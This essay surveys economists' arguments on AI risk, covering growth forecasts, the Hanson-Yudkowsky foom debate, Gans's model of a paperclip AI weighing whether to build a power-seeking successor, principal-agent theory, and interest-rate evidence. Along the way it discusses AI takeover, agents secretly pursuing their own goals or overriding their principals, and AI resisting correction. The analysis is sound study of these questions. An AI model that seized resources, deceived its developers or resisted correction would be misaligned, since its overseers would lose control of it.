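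Aghion and his co-authors also explained how a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back growth. If a research project is 90% computer work and 10% laboratory experiments, an infinitely fast AI makes it only ten times faster, and if the split is even, only twice as fast. Economists call the slow tasks bottlenecks or weak links, and the logic is the same as in Baumol's cost disease. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek later surveyed models of this kind and found that they can produce anything from stagnation to unlimited growth, depending largely on which tasks AI can take over and how well it substitutes for people.

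The limit lasts only until robots can run the experiments too. Even if AI research could speed up by at most ten times, it would make a decade of progress in a year, and the people responsible for safety would have a year to keep up with it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the fullest case for taking the explosion seriously. They offer three reasons to think AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. First, firms cannot manufacture more human workers when output rises, but they could build more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating much of the economy within a short time would raise output sharply, the only one of the three effects that resembles Acemoglu's.

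They then examine nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and slow automation. They conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that high confidence in it would be a mistake. This is a sensible position, although many unlikely outcomes also cannot be ruled out. One objection concerns alignment, since firms may hold back AI that they cannot trust. In that case growth would be low because AI was dangerous, so it would be wrong to infer from low growth that AI is safe.

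### Capable models and unclear productivity in 2026

In July 2026, Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he would revise his 2024 estimate. Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically", according to Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He said that AI models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed more slowly. He added that AI agents made the future more uncertain because they might help build those applications within two or three years.

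In August, Acemoglu was blunter about what AI can do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, quotes him as saying that people must have their heads in the sand to think AI is still a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a program that strings words together without understanding them. He praised its mathematical proofs but said it needed a lot of "detailed babysitting". He also said he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Employment in customer service, for example, had barely changed.

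Analysts still disagree about whether AI is raising productivity growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* argues that AI is not yet causing a productivity boom because firms have to reorganise their work first, a reason many economists also gave in the growth survey. It notes that much of America's productivity revival in the 1990s came from retail, not Silicon Valley. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* takes the opposite view and describes a bet between two productivity specialists on how fast productivity will grow.

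Acemoglu's estimate is hard to test with such figures. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online reply to his paper, calculates that it amounts to about 0.06% a year. Productivity growth varies by far more than that from year to year for other reasons. If Aghion and Bunel's larger estimate is right, the extra growth should become visible within several years. But a short boom would not refute Acemoglu, who told Cowen that he expects one or two years of very rapid growth before 2034.

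Explosive growth models are even harder to test at present. They predict an explosion only once AI does nearly all of the work, including research, so weak productivity growth in 2026 is compatible with them. A better test would be whether teams where AI already does much of the research produce results faster than before. If they didn't, the case for an explosion would be considerably weaker. Coding is a large part of AI research and the one area where Acemoglu sees wide adoption, so this evidence may appear in AI research sooner than in the national accounts.

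### The harms Acemoglu puts first

Acemoglu thinks AI is dangerous, but the dangers he emphasises come from people and institutions. In his interviews in the summer of 2026 he worried about joblessness, corporate power and the health of democracy, and gave no probability of extinction. He told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50% to 70% of people lost their jobs and their sense of dignity. In June he had said that societies where 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work had historically had revolutions.

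Acemoglu also fears that AI will concentrate power, because companies gather all the data they can and build one model to do everything. Cowen objected that cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, keep the market competitive. Acemoglu put the probability that the companies behind the leading models fail to capture the gains at about 30%, a number he admitted he was making up. *Power and Progress*, his 2023 book with Simon Johnson, also criticised the use of AI to monitor workers and citizens. He has long complained that companies automate work for small savings when they could build tools that let nurses or electricians do more.

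These worries sometimes come under the same label as the safety researchers'. The Singju Post (2026) calls AI an "existential threat" in its introduction to an April conversation between Acemoglu, David Autor and the comedian Jon Stewart, but describes the topics as office jobs and the power of a few technology companies. The remedies overlap only partly. Wage insurance would not stop an AI system that deceives its developers, but Acemoglu also wants global safety rules, cooperation with China and an AI race that does not "get out of control", all of which a safety researcher could endorse.

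He told Lichtenberg that about 80% of the public discussion of AI was "brainless", by which he meant speculative or close to fiction. His examples were debates about capitalism and "colonizing AI", not extinction scenarios.

### From modest growth to low risk

There is some reason to infer low risk from modest growth. Slow adoption gives AI systems fewer opportunities to do harm and governments more time to respond, and physical bottlenecks would keep AI dependent on people to run its hardware. Slow adoption could also reduce the revenue that pays for more capable models.

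AI could take over without first causing a growth explosion. GDP weights each activity by what people pay for it, which has little to do with how dangerous the activity is. If AI companies employed 10,000 researchers at $1 million each in a $30 trillion economy, their pay would total $10 billion, or about 0.03% of output. By Hulten's theorem, an AI that did all their work for free would raise national productivity by about 0.03%, less than Acemoglu estimates AI will add in a single year. Safety researchers would regard this as one of the most dangerous events in the history of AI, because AI would be designing its successors. An AI that halved the cost of running shops would add far more to growth and would probably do far less harm.

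The break-in at Hugging Face happened while economists were still arguing over whether AI had raised productivity. Harmful abilities can therefore come before a clear economic effect, which makes growth statistics a poor early warning. The break-in was very far from a takeover, though, so it does not show that a takeover could happen in a stagnant economy.

Acemoglu's ten-year horizon limits the inference further. He estimates the savings from experiments with 2023 tools, and his formula treats those savings as fixed. When a machine first becomes cheap enough to replace a worker, the saving is close to zero, but it grows as the machine improves, provided the worker's wage does not fall. An estimate made early in that process will therefore understate later savings, even if every measurement is correct. His estimate may still prove right for 2034 because firms adopt new tools slowly.

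Acemoglu's low estimate is not evidence about systems that can do nearly everything people do, and he does not claim that it is. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and that he doubted it was near. The typical economist in the 2026 growth survey, by contrast, forecast modest growth even assuming very capable AI. Acemoglu's estimate depends on how far AI will advance by 2034, which computer scientists are at least as well placed as economists to judge. If AI advances further than he expects, his formula gives no reason to expect either modest growth or safety.

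## Hanson and Gans on why a powerful AI might not take over

Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans take superintelligent AI seriously but see reasons it might not take over. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that innovation is too widely spread for one AI system to get far ahead of all the others. Gans, of the University of Toronto, argues that an AI might refuse to seek power because it would first have to build a stronger AI that it could not control. Both arguments could hold even if economic growth were rapid, so they bear more directly on human control than the estimates by Nordhaus and Acemoglu do.

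### Hanson's case against a sudden leap

In late 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a blog they had shared. Yudkowsky feared "foom", a burst of self-improvement in which an obscure AI system overtakes the rest of the world, perhaps within days. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the posts, Hanson asks readers to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this plan, and Hanson asks why a small AI project should be more believable.

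Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that making a tool productive takes "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

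Engelbart's example is good evidence about tools, but AI could differ in an important way. His inventions made his existing researchers more productive, whereas an AI able to do research would add thousands of new ones, which might supply many of the small insights themselves.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the leading competitor pulls ahead. A leader gains more when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning one round helps to win the next. The gap shrinks when rivals can copy each other and share technical standards. Firms that supply the winner share in its gains through trade, and governments can use antitrust rules to stop a few firms from winning too much. Hanson thinks information leaks are the main reason farming and industry left competitors less unequal than earlier innovations did.

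Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Most of the debate is about this item, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and saw no reason why AI systems should accumulate advantages faster than teams of people with tools.

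### Yudkowsky on self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares recursivity to using the interest from a bond to buy more bonds, so that the interest compounds instead of staying the same each year. So far, the technology that human brains produce has hardly improved the brains themselves. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would feed its improvements back into the thinking that produced them. Yudkowsky expects such a process either to "peter out rapidly" or to accelerate explosively ("foom"), because steady progress at a human pace would require an improbably exact balance.

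Self-improvement gives an AI steady progress only if each gain is almost exactly as large as the last. Suppose the first round makes an AI 10 points better on some scale. If each gain makes possible another half as large, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each gain is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the first three are 10, 12 and 14.4, and the eleventh is about 62.

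But the ratio does not determine the speed. If each round takes a week, the eleventh arrives within three months, but if each requires a year of experiments and new hardware, people have a decade to respond. One reader objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that compound growth can have any rate, so the equation does not show whether growth would be fast or slow. Yudkowsky answered such doubts by arguing that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, and that people expect AI to fall within it only because it is the part they know. His argument is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of gradual change, but it does not establish that the change would take days.

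AI development since 2008 has supported part of Hanson's case and part of Yudkowsky's. Progress has come from large companies with rivals close behind, rather than from an unknown project that surprised the world. This is much what Hanson would predict, but he expected the first human-level AI to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, as the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out. Yudkowsky has since written that machine learning generalised earlier and faster than he had argued in the debate.

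The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether AI speeds up AI research is suggestive but thin. The interviews by Field and colleagues and the employees' statement of July 2026 show that many people in the field take the automation of AI research seriously, and even Acemoglu sees wide adoption of AI in coding, though under close human supervision. These reports support the view that AI already does some of the work of improving AI, with people still directing it. But Yudkowsky's argument requires each improvement to make the next one larger or quicker, and the reports do not measure whether that happens.

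Judged by Hanson's list, the outlook for the next few years is mixed. Models that anyone can download help rivals keep up. But the leading companies publish less and less of their research, so one of his main reasons for optimism, that information leaks, may be getting weaker. A company that automated its research and kept the results secret would be quite similar to UberTool.

Even if Hanson is right that no single system will pull ahead, people could still lose control to many systems together. He concedes that humans mostly displaced other pre-human species, which he explains by saying that those species could not share innovations well. His argument is therefore reassuring only if people continue to share in what AI systems invent. If the systems could learn from each other much faster than people could learn from them, humans would be in the position of the earlier species. Paul Christiano,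 who succeeded Hanson as the best-known defender of gradual progress, is very worried about a takeover.

### An unusual economist who wants to wait

Hanson's views are unusual among economists. He describes history as a series of growth modes, with the economy doubling faster in each than in the one before, and he has written a book about an economy of uploaded brains. A writer for the economics site Econlib agreed with him that superintelligence would come gradually if it came at all, but was surprised that he found it plausible.

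Hanson advises waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that people will know more about the problem later and that money spent on it now has other uses. He thinks foom, a sudden leap in AI capability, is much less likely than Yudkowsky does. Yet in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* he calls it the main reason for society to be concerned already, because it would leave no time to learn. He has also likened fears about AI to fears about immigrants and about young people who question tradition.

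*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes Hanson comparing the control of AI to the control of an organisation. Hanson writes that people in 1500 could have done little to prepare for the organisations of the twentieth century, and that efforts at control work best when they draw on experience with "concrete fielded systems". This was a reasonable argument for delay when such AI systems did not exist, but it is much weaker now that engineers can study the break-in at Hugging Face. By Hanson's own standard, at least some of the work on controlling AI should start now.

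### Gans's reluctant paperclip maker

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known story about misaligned AI. Someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts everything within reach into paperclips and paperclip factories. Gans asks what the AI would have to do to reach that point.

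Ordinary economic models assume that people trade because they gain from it. Gans instead uses a "jungle" model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the strong take from the weak. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1, and anyone can seize everything a weaker person owns. If an AI is stronger than everyone and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything.

Gans then assumes instead that the AI starts with no power and must spend resources to gain it. In an invented example, humanity owns 100 units, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. The table shows what the AI keeps after spending resources on power, at two different costs.

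| Share of people the AI can overpower | Resources seized | Kept if power costs 60 × share² | Kept if power costs 40 × share² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| 83% | 83 | 42 | 56 |
| 100% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In Gans's model, when gaining power takes a lot of resources, the AI stops after overpowering about five-sixths of humanity, because overpowering the strongest people would use up more than they own. When it takes fewer resources, the AI takes everything. Gans calls only the second outcome an apocalypse, though most people would find the first no better. The AI must also fund each step with what it has already taken, so it needs a way to begin that takes few resources, such as persuasion or trade.

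His optimistic result comes from two further assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals. Gans defends this with the old argument that specialists do better than generalists.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

To gain power, the paperclip maker would therefore have to switch on a second AI that wants power and would soon be stronger than its creator. The second AI would keep whatever it seized, including the paperclip maker's own resources, and use it to gain more power. The paperclip maker foresees this and would rather make some paperclips than none, so it leaves the second AI switched off. It will still employ research AIs, because they have no power to take anything from it. Since the paperclip maker cannot seize resources, it has to trade for them, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people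 worse off.

In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's blog had already suggested in passing that a "parent" AI might face the same dilemma about its descendant. Gans adds the conditions under which the dilemma would deter the parent from creating the descendant.

### Where the result fails

Gans acknowledges that his result fails if the AI can control its successor. People struggle to give an AI the right goal partly because they cannot write down everything they value. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might find it easier to specify a successor's goal. Gans replies that even a successor told to hand over what it gains could never be certain it had gathered enough power, and would be reluctant to switch itself off. This is plausible, but it assumes that a superintelligent engineer would be no better than people at controlling the AI it builds.

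The paperclip maker might also build a successor without being sure of its loyalty. Suppose that in the cheaper case it can earn 5 units by trade, or 60 through a loyal successor, and gets nothing if the successor betrays it. If it maximises its expected resources, it will take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty is above 5/60, or about 8%. A cautious machine would need a higher chance, while one that expected people to switch it off soon would accept a lower one, because peaceful trade would then be worth less than 5 units. *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans, 2018), a summary for general readers, says the danger returns if AI can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence", but the example suggests that much less confidence could be enough.

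The result also fails if the AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent. Gans calls this an integrated AI, one that learns and changes while remaining committed to its original goal. In that case his first assumption is false, and the AI seizes any resources that would gain it more than it would use up in taking them, as in the table. He says he cannot tell whether such an AI is possible and asks AI researchers to study the question. The evidence from today's systems is mixed. Developers make a model more capable by training it further, which can change its goals, so a model that wanted to keep its goals might hesitate to improve itself this way. But it could also gain power by running more copies of itself, and if its goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, exact copies would share that goal.

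Another weakness of Gans's model is that it contains only one AI. If there were several, each might try to build a powerful successor before the others did. Competition already pushes human developers to build systems they may be unable to control, and it could push AIs to do the same.

Gans offers his model as a list of things to find out, and that is its best use. He thinks this kind of catastrophe is less likely than non-economists believe, but he does not call for complacency. He sees a greater danger in a person deliberately building an AI whose goal is to acquire power. His argument does not rule that out, because it depends on an AI being reluctant to create a power-seeking AI, and in this case a person would create it.

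### Do cleverer agents cost their principals more?

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone must rely on an agent who knows more than they do and has different goals. Gans doubts that the standard remedies could control a superintelligence, because they are imperfect and cannot eliminate large risks. Hanson finds principal-agent theory much more reassuring than Gans does.

Hanson's essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to a gradual scenario by Christiano, in which AI gets very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police. Those goals diverge from what people want, and systems that seek influence spread through companies and governments until people could not recover if the systems failed together. Hanson objects that this would require enormous "agency rents", meaning what agents gain because others can't see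 everything they know and do.

A small example shows why the rents in such models are usually modest. A project is worth 100 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80% of the time if the manager works hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't, and hard work costs him 10. An owner who could watch him would pay him 10 and keep 70 on average. An owner who can't must offer a bonus for success of at least 25, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, and 40% of 25 is 10. With a bonus of 25, he earns 20 on average, which covers the 10 his effort costs him and leaves him a rent of 10. The owner keeps 60 on average, 10 less than if she could watch him.

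The manager in this example already calculates perfectly, as agents in such models typically do, so making him cleverer changes nothing, as Hanson points out. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch looking for advisers would do worse on average with more capable ones. But the loss is small only because the manager has just two choices, to work or to shirk. If he could also empty the owner's bank account and escape punishment, a bonus of 25 would not stop him. A more intelligent agent may be dangerous because it can find choices like this that the owner never considered.

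Edward V of England was a real counterpart to Hanson's monarch. In 1483, when Edward was twelve, Richard, Duke of Gloucester, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne, and the boy disappeared. One case doesn't show what happens on average, but it illustrates a kind of loss that can't be measured in wages and bonuses.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for models closer to the AI case and consulted several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out an unforeseen catastrophe. A small change in a model's assumptions can also produce a very different best contract. One commenter noted that Carlier and Davidson don't say how they searched, which makes it harder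 to judge whether papers with a less rational principal are really rare.

They also asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large rents. He said no, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years and later use the accumulated influence against people. Similarly, a worker who overcharges his employer a little and buys a gun with the money has collected only a small rent. Principal-agent models measure that rent but don't account for any harm he later does with the gun.

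Hanson answered in the comments that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who say AI is different. He added that critics could dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that if unforeseen actions mattered much in ordinary life, economists would have had good reason to model them. Carlier and Davidson reported that the economists they consulted found such models uninformative, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that supply and demand models are useful even though the same is true of them.

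Hanson is right that the principal-agent literature offers no support for a catastrophe, but it also offers little reassurance, because it has hardly studied agents far more capable than their principals. Hanson also writes that agency relations get harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, and when they can coordinate more easily. Both conditions could easily hold for large numbers of AI agents running on the same model. Competition between those agents might keep their rents low, as Carlier and Davidson point out, but only if the agents did not cooperate.

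Some researchers now apply principal-agent theory directly to AI. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Phelps and Ranson (2023) describe an experiment in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's wishes in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals fit categories economists defined long ago. This work shows that the theory fits AI, but not that the losses would be small.

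### Gaps in the contract

For losses to stay modest, somebody must also be able to punish a dishonest agent. Stuart Armstrong objects to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so the outcome depends on whether institutions or rivals could catch and punish a powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would soon stop using AI systems if they could not enforce agreements with them. This is reasonable for failures that people notice early and can reverse, but a system that behaved well until it was powerful would give people no reason to stop using it before then.

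Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain how much enforcement people take for granted. In their example, a worker is paid for every box she carries across a room, and someone later puts a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

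Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think programmers could solve this by writing down society's norms, because norms depend too much on circumstances. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, for example, the worker should probably knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that counts the condemnation against those actions.

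Modern language models have made the first half of that proposal much easier, since a chatbot can explain why one should not break a vase. The second half is harder because a fine does little to deter a system with no money of its own, and an AI can understand a norm without giving it any weight. Hanson's confidence in institutions would be justified if AI systems either cared about these norms or had something to lose by breaking them, but intelligence alone does not guarantee either.

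Economists also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for one task can draw effort away from others, as when schools pay teachers by test scores and get less creative teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. If engineers can reward speed accurately but courtesy only roughly, it may be best not to reward speed as strongly as they could. This lesson is practical for today's systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say their suggestions for an AI that actively resists correction are more speculative. These include having to "buy out" the machine so that it accepts a new goal.

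### Naudé's case for studying science fiction

Wim Naudé, an economist then at RWTH Aachen University, concludes in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that existential risk from AI is "still science fiction". He says that this should not keep economists from studying it, since it doesn't deter philosophers, and he even considers the threat from an extraterrestrial AI.

Naudé doubts the danger because of a point from decision theory. AI systems maximise expected utility, which works only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are well defined. Chess is a small world, and a chess program cannot threaten anyone outside it. Naudé therefore sees problems of AI safety, but perhaps no alignment problem as such. The small-world description was fair for much of the AI in use when he wrote, the month OpenAI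 released ChatGPT. It fits much less well with agents that write programs and search the internet, because nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance.

Naudé wants economists to contribute more because he fears that the subject will otherwise lose credibility. He blames the "Pascalian fanaticism" of longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. He illustrates the problem with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks his victim for the $10 in his wallet and promises to bring him $1 million later. If the mugger has a one in 10,000 chance of keeping his word, the offer has an expected value of $100 (Naudé's own figure for the chance is too small to give this result). The victim should obviously refuse, so something is wrong with letting huge rewards outweigh tiny probabilities.

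This is a good objection to spending a fortune to prevent a one-in-a-billion disaster on the grounds that trillions of future lives are at stake, but it does not apply to most forecasts of AI catastrophe. The typical AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10%, and households routinely insure against fires far less likely than that.

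## Cowen's demand for a model and the evidence of interest rates

Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, wanted people who predict AI catastrophes to work more like economists. In 2023 he complained that they had no formal, peer-reviewed model of how AI would destroy humanity, and that they did not bet on their predictions in financial markets, where people who foresee a disaster before others do can usually profit. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also argued that they would give up too much freedom, and give the state too much power, to reduce an uncertain risk.

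Economists have since published formal models that weigh existential risk against economic growth, such as the one in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The complaint about markets is harder to answer, because interest rates offer some evidence of what investors expect from AI.

### Does uncertainty favour safety?

Cowen's broader reason for doubt is that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology. In The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he writes that nearly all Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", physically safe and without truly radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, but he regards extinction as one remote possibility among many and doubts that reasoning can produce a confident forecast of it. A similar column in Advisor Perspectives (November 2023) points out that people also misused the printing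 press and electricity, and argues that stopping or even slowing either would have been a mistake.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which concludes that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He adds that people used to reason the same way about when advanced AI would arrive, and that an event whose date nobody knows sometimes happens soon.

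Alexander is slightly unfair to Cowen, who doesn't promise that things will be fine, but is right that a low estimate of the risk has to come from evidence rather than ignorance. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the future and gives every outcome on her list the same probability. If the list has two outcomes, people keeping control and people losing it, she puts the risk at 50%. If she then divides the futures in which people keep control into 99 varieties, her estimate falls to 1%, although she has learned nothing.

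The history of the printing press and electricity is some evidence, but neither technology could pursue its own goals. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* objects that Cowen also thought recent AI progress was impossible to predict, and that the people who predicted it are the ones who worry about control. This is a good reason to listen to them, though people who correctly predict how capable AI will become can still be wrong about how it will behave.

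Cowen's belief in radical uncertainty is also hard to reconcile with his complaints. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can write a reliable model of it. Market prices would not help either, because they are useful evidence only if investors can see at least some way ahead.

### Why a boom and an extinction would both raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, later retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates would be very high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse. Real interest rates are what lenders earn after inflation. The paper considers two extreme cases, "aligned" AI that raises economic growth above 30% a year and "unaligned" AI that kills everyone.

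Share prices are much less informative, because a boom might raise them while extinction would make them worthless. Even in a boom, unlisted companies might earn the profits, or governments might seize them.

Interest rates should go up in both cases because of what economists call consumption smoothing. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to go without things today, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. Both will save less or borrow more, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders. The argument in symbols is:

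1. A saver who puts aside one dollar gives up the benefit of spending it now. This benefit is her marginal utility, u′(C₀), where C₀ is what she consumes this year.
2. Next year she has 1 + r dollars, where r is the real interest rate, and each brings her a benefit of u′(C₁). She discounts this benefit for impatience at a rate ρ, her time preference. She also enjoys it only if humanity survives the year, which has a probability of 1 − δ.
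3. She is content with what she saves when the cost equals the expected benefit, so u′(C₀) = (1 − δ)(1 + r)u′(C₁)/(1 + ρ).
4. An extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer. If her consumption grows at a rate g, its value falls to (1 + g)^(−θ) of what it was. The number θ is her aversion to inequality over time, meaning how much she dislikes being poor now and rich later.
5. Rearranging gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ/(1 − δ). For small rates this is close to r = ρ + δ + θg, or time preference, plus the annual risk of extinction, plus aversion to inequality over time multiplied by growth.

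The table applies the simple formula with a time preference of 1%. The first two rates for θ = 1 come from Chow and colleagues, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Case | Growth (g) | Annual extinction risk (δ) | Real rate if θ = 1 | Real rate if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Fast growth | 30% | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| Danger of extinction | 1% | 3% | 5% | 4.5% |

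Explosive growth would raise interest rates far more than even an extreme fear of extinction. A risk of 3% a year adds up to a 60% chance of extinction within 30 years, yet it raises the real rate by only three percentage points. A 20% chance over the same period works out to a risk of about 0.75% a year, which adds only 0.75 points. Investors could therefore share much of the safety researchers' fear without a noticeable effect on the bond market.

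Chow and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of growth, such as growth with very uncertain gains, would not raise interest rates. Suppose AI is equally likely to make a saver ten times richer or to halve her income. On average she will be more than five times as rich. But if θ is 1, an extra dollar will be worth a tenth as much to her in the good case and twice as much in the bad one, which averages 1.05 times its value today. She will therefore want to save slightly more, which lowers interest rates.

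New goods are another exception. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People soon tire of having more of the same goods, but if AI invented a treatment that added decades of healthy life, they might want to save for it however rich they were. Rates might also stay low if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases, the danger of extinction would still raise rates.

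### What long-term rates have shown

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds, which pay a real rate directly, and professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over the next ten years, real rates rose by about half a point on average. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth also tended to be faster in the 10 to 20 years after real rates were high.

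Expected growth and real interest rates are linked, but weakly. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so a modest movement in rates is very weak evidence about growth expectations. Chow and colleagues reply that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh all other influences on rates. This is plausible for 30% growth, but it is an extrapolation, since their data include no country where expected growth was close to that.

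Their evidence that a risk of death reduces saving comes from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the mechanism but may understate the effect of extinction risk, because a dying person can still save for her children, while extinction would leave nobody to inherit.

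The three economists first published their argument in January 2023 as a blog post, *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so the economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that prices already reflect what investors know, favours the first explanation.

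Low rates are much better evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation than that they see no serious chance of one. Suppose a bond pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. With ordinary growth and the 2% rate in the table, it is worth about $55 today. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 30% after 20 years, the bond would be worth less than $5. If they gave that boom a 10% chance, it would be worth about $50, a real rate of 2.3%. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would have almost the same effect. An increase from 2% to 2.3% would be very hard to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

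In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin puts the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He estimates that long-term rates had risen by three to four percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, and thinks the main cause is probably monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Technology companies' borrowing for data centres probably also pushes rates up; Meta alone had issued a bond of about $27 billion. Investors have also had to allow for tariffs and the conflict that began in Iran in February, both of which the Bank for International Settlements mentions in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026).

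Halperin considers an interest rate of 2.75% far too low for investors who confidently expect 30% growth soon, but he says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. The rate is even less informative about extinction. With a time preference of 1% and θ = 1, a rate of 2.75% fits two cases equally well: growth of 1.75% with no extinction risk, or growth of 1% with an extinction risk of 0.75% a year, which is the 20% chance over 30 years from the earlier example.

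### Bond yields when new models appear

Economists can avoid some of this ambiguity by looking at how rates move when AI news arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns bonds offer at their current price, fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the fall was more than 0.1 percentage points.

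Other events could also have moved yields in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same period. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the fall in yields was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30. They then split the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

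This is good evidence that investors pay attention to AI progress, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In a simple model with one typical investor, a fall in yields means she expects less growth or a lower chance of an extreme event, either extinction or unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme event by 0.098 percentage points.

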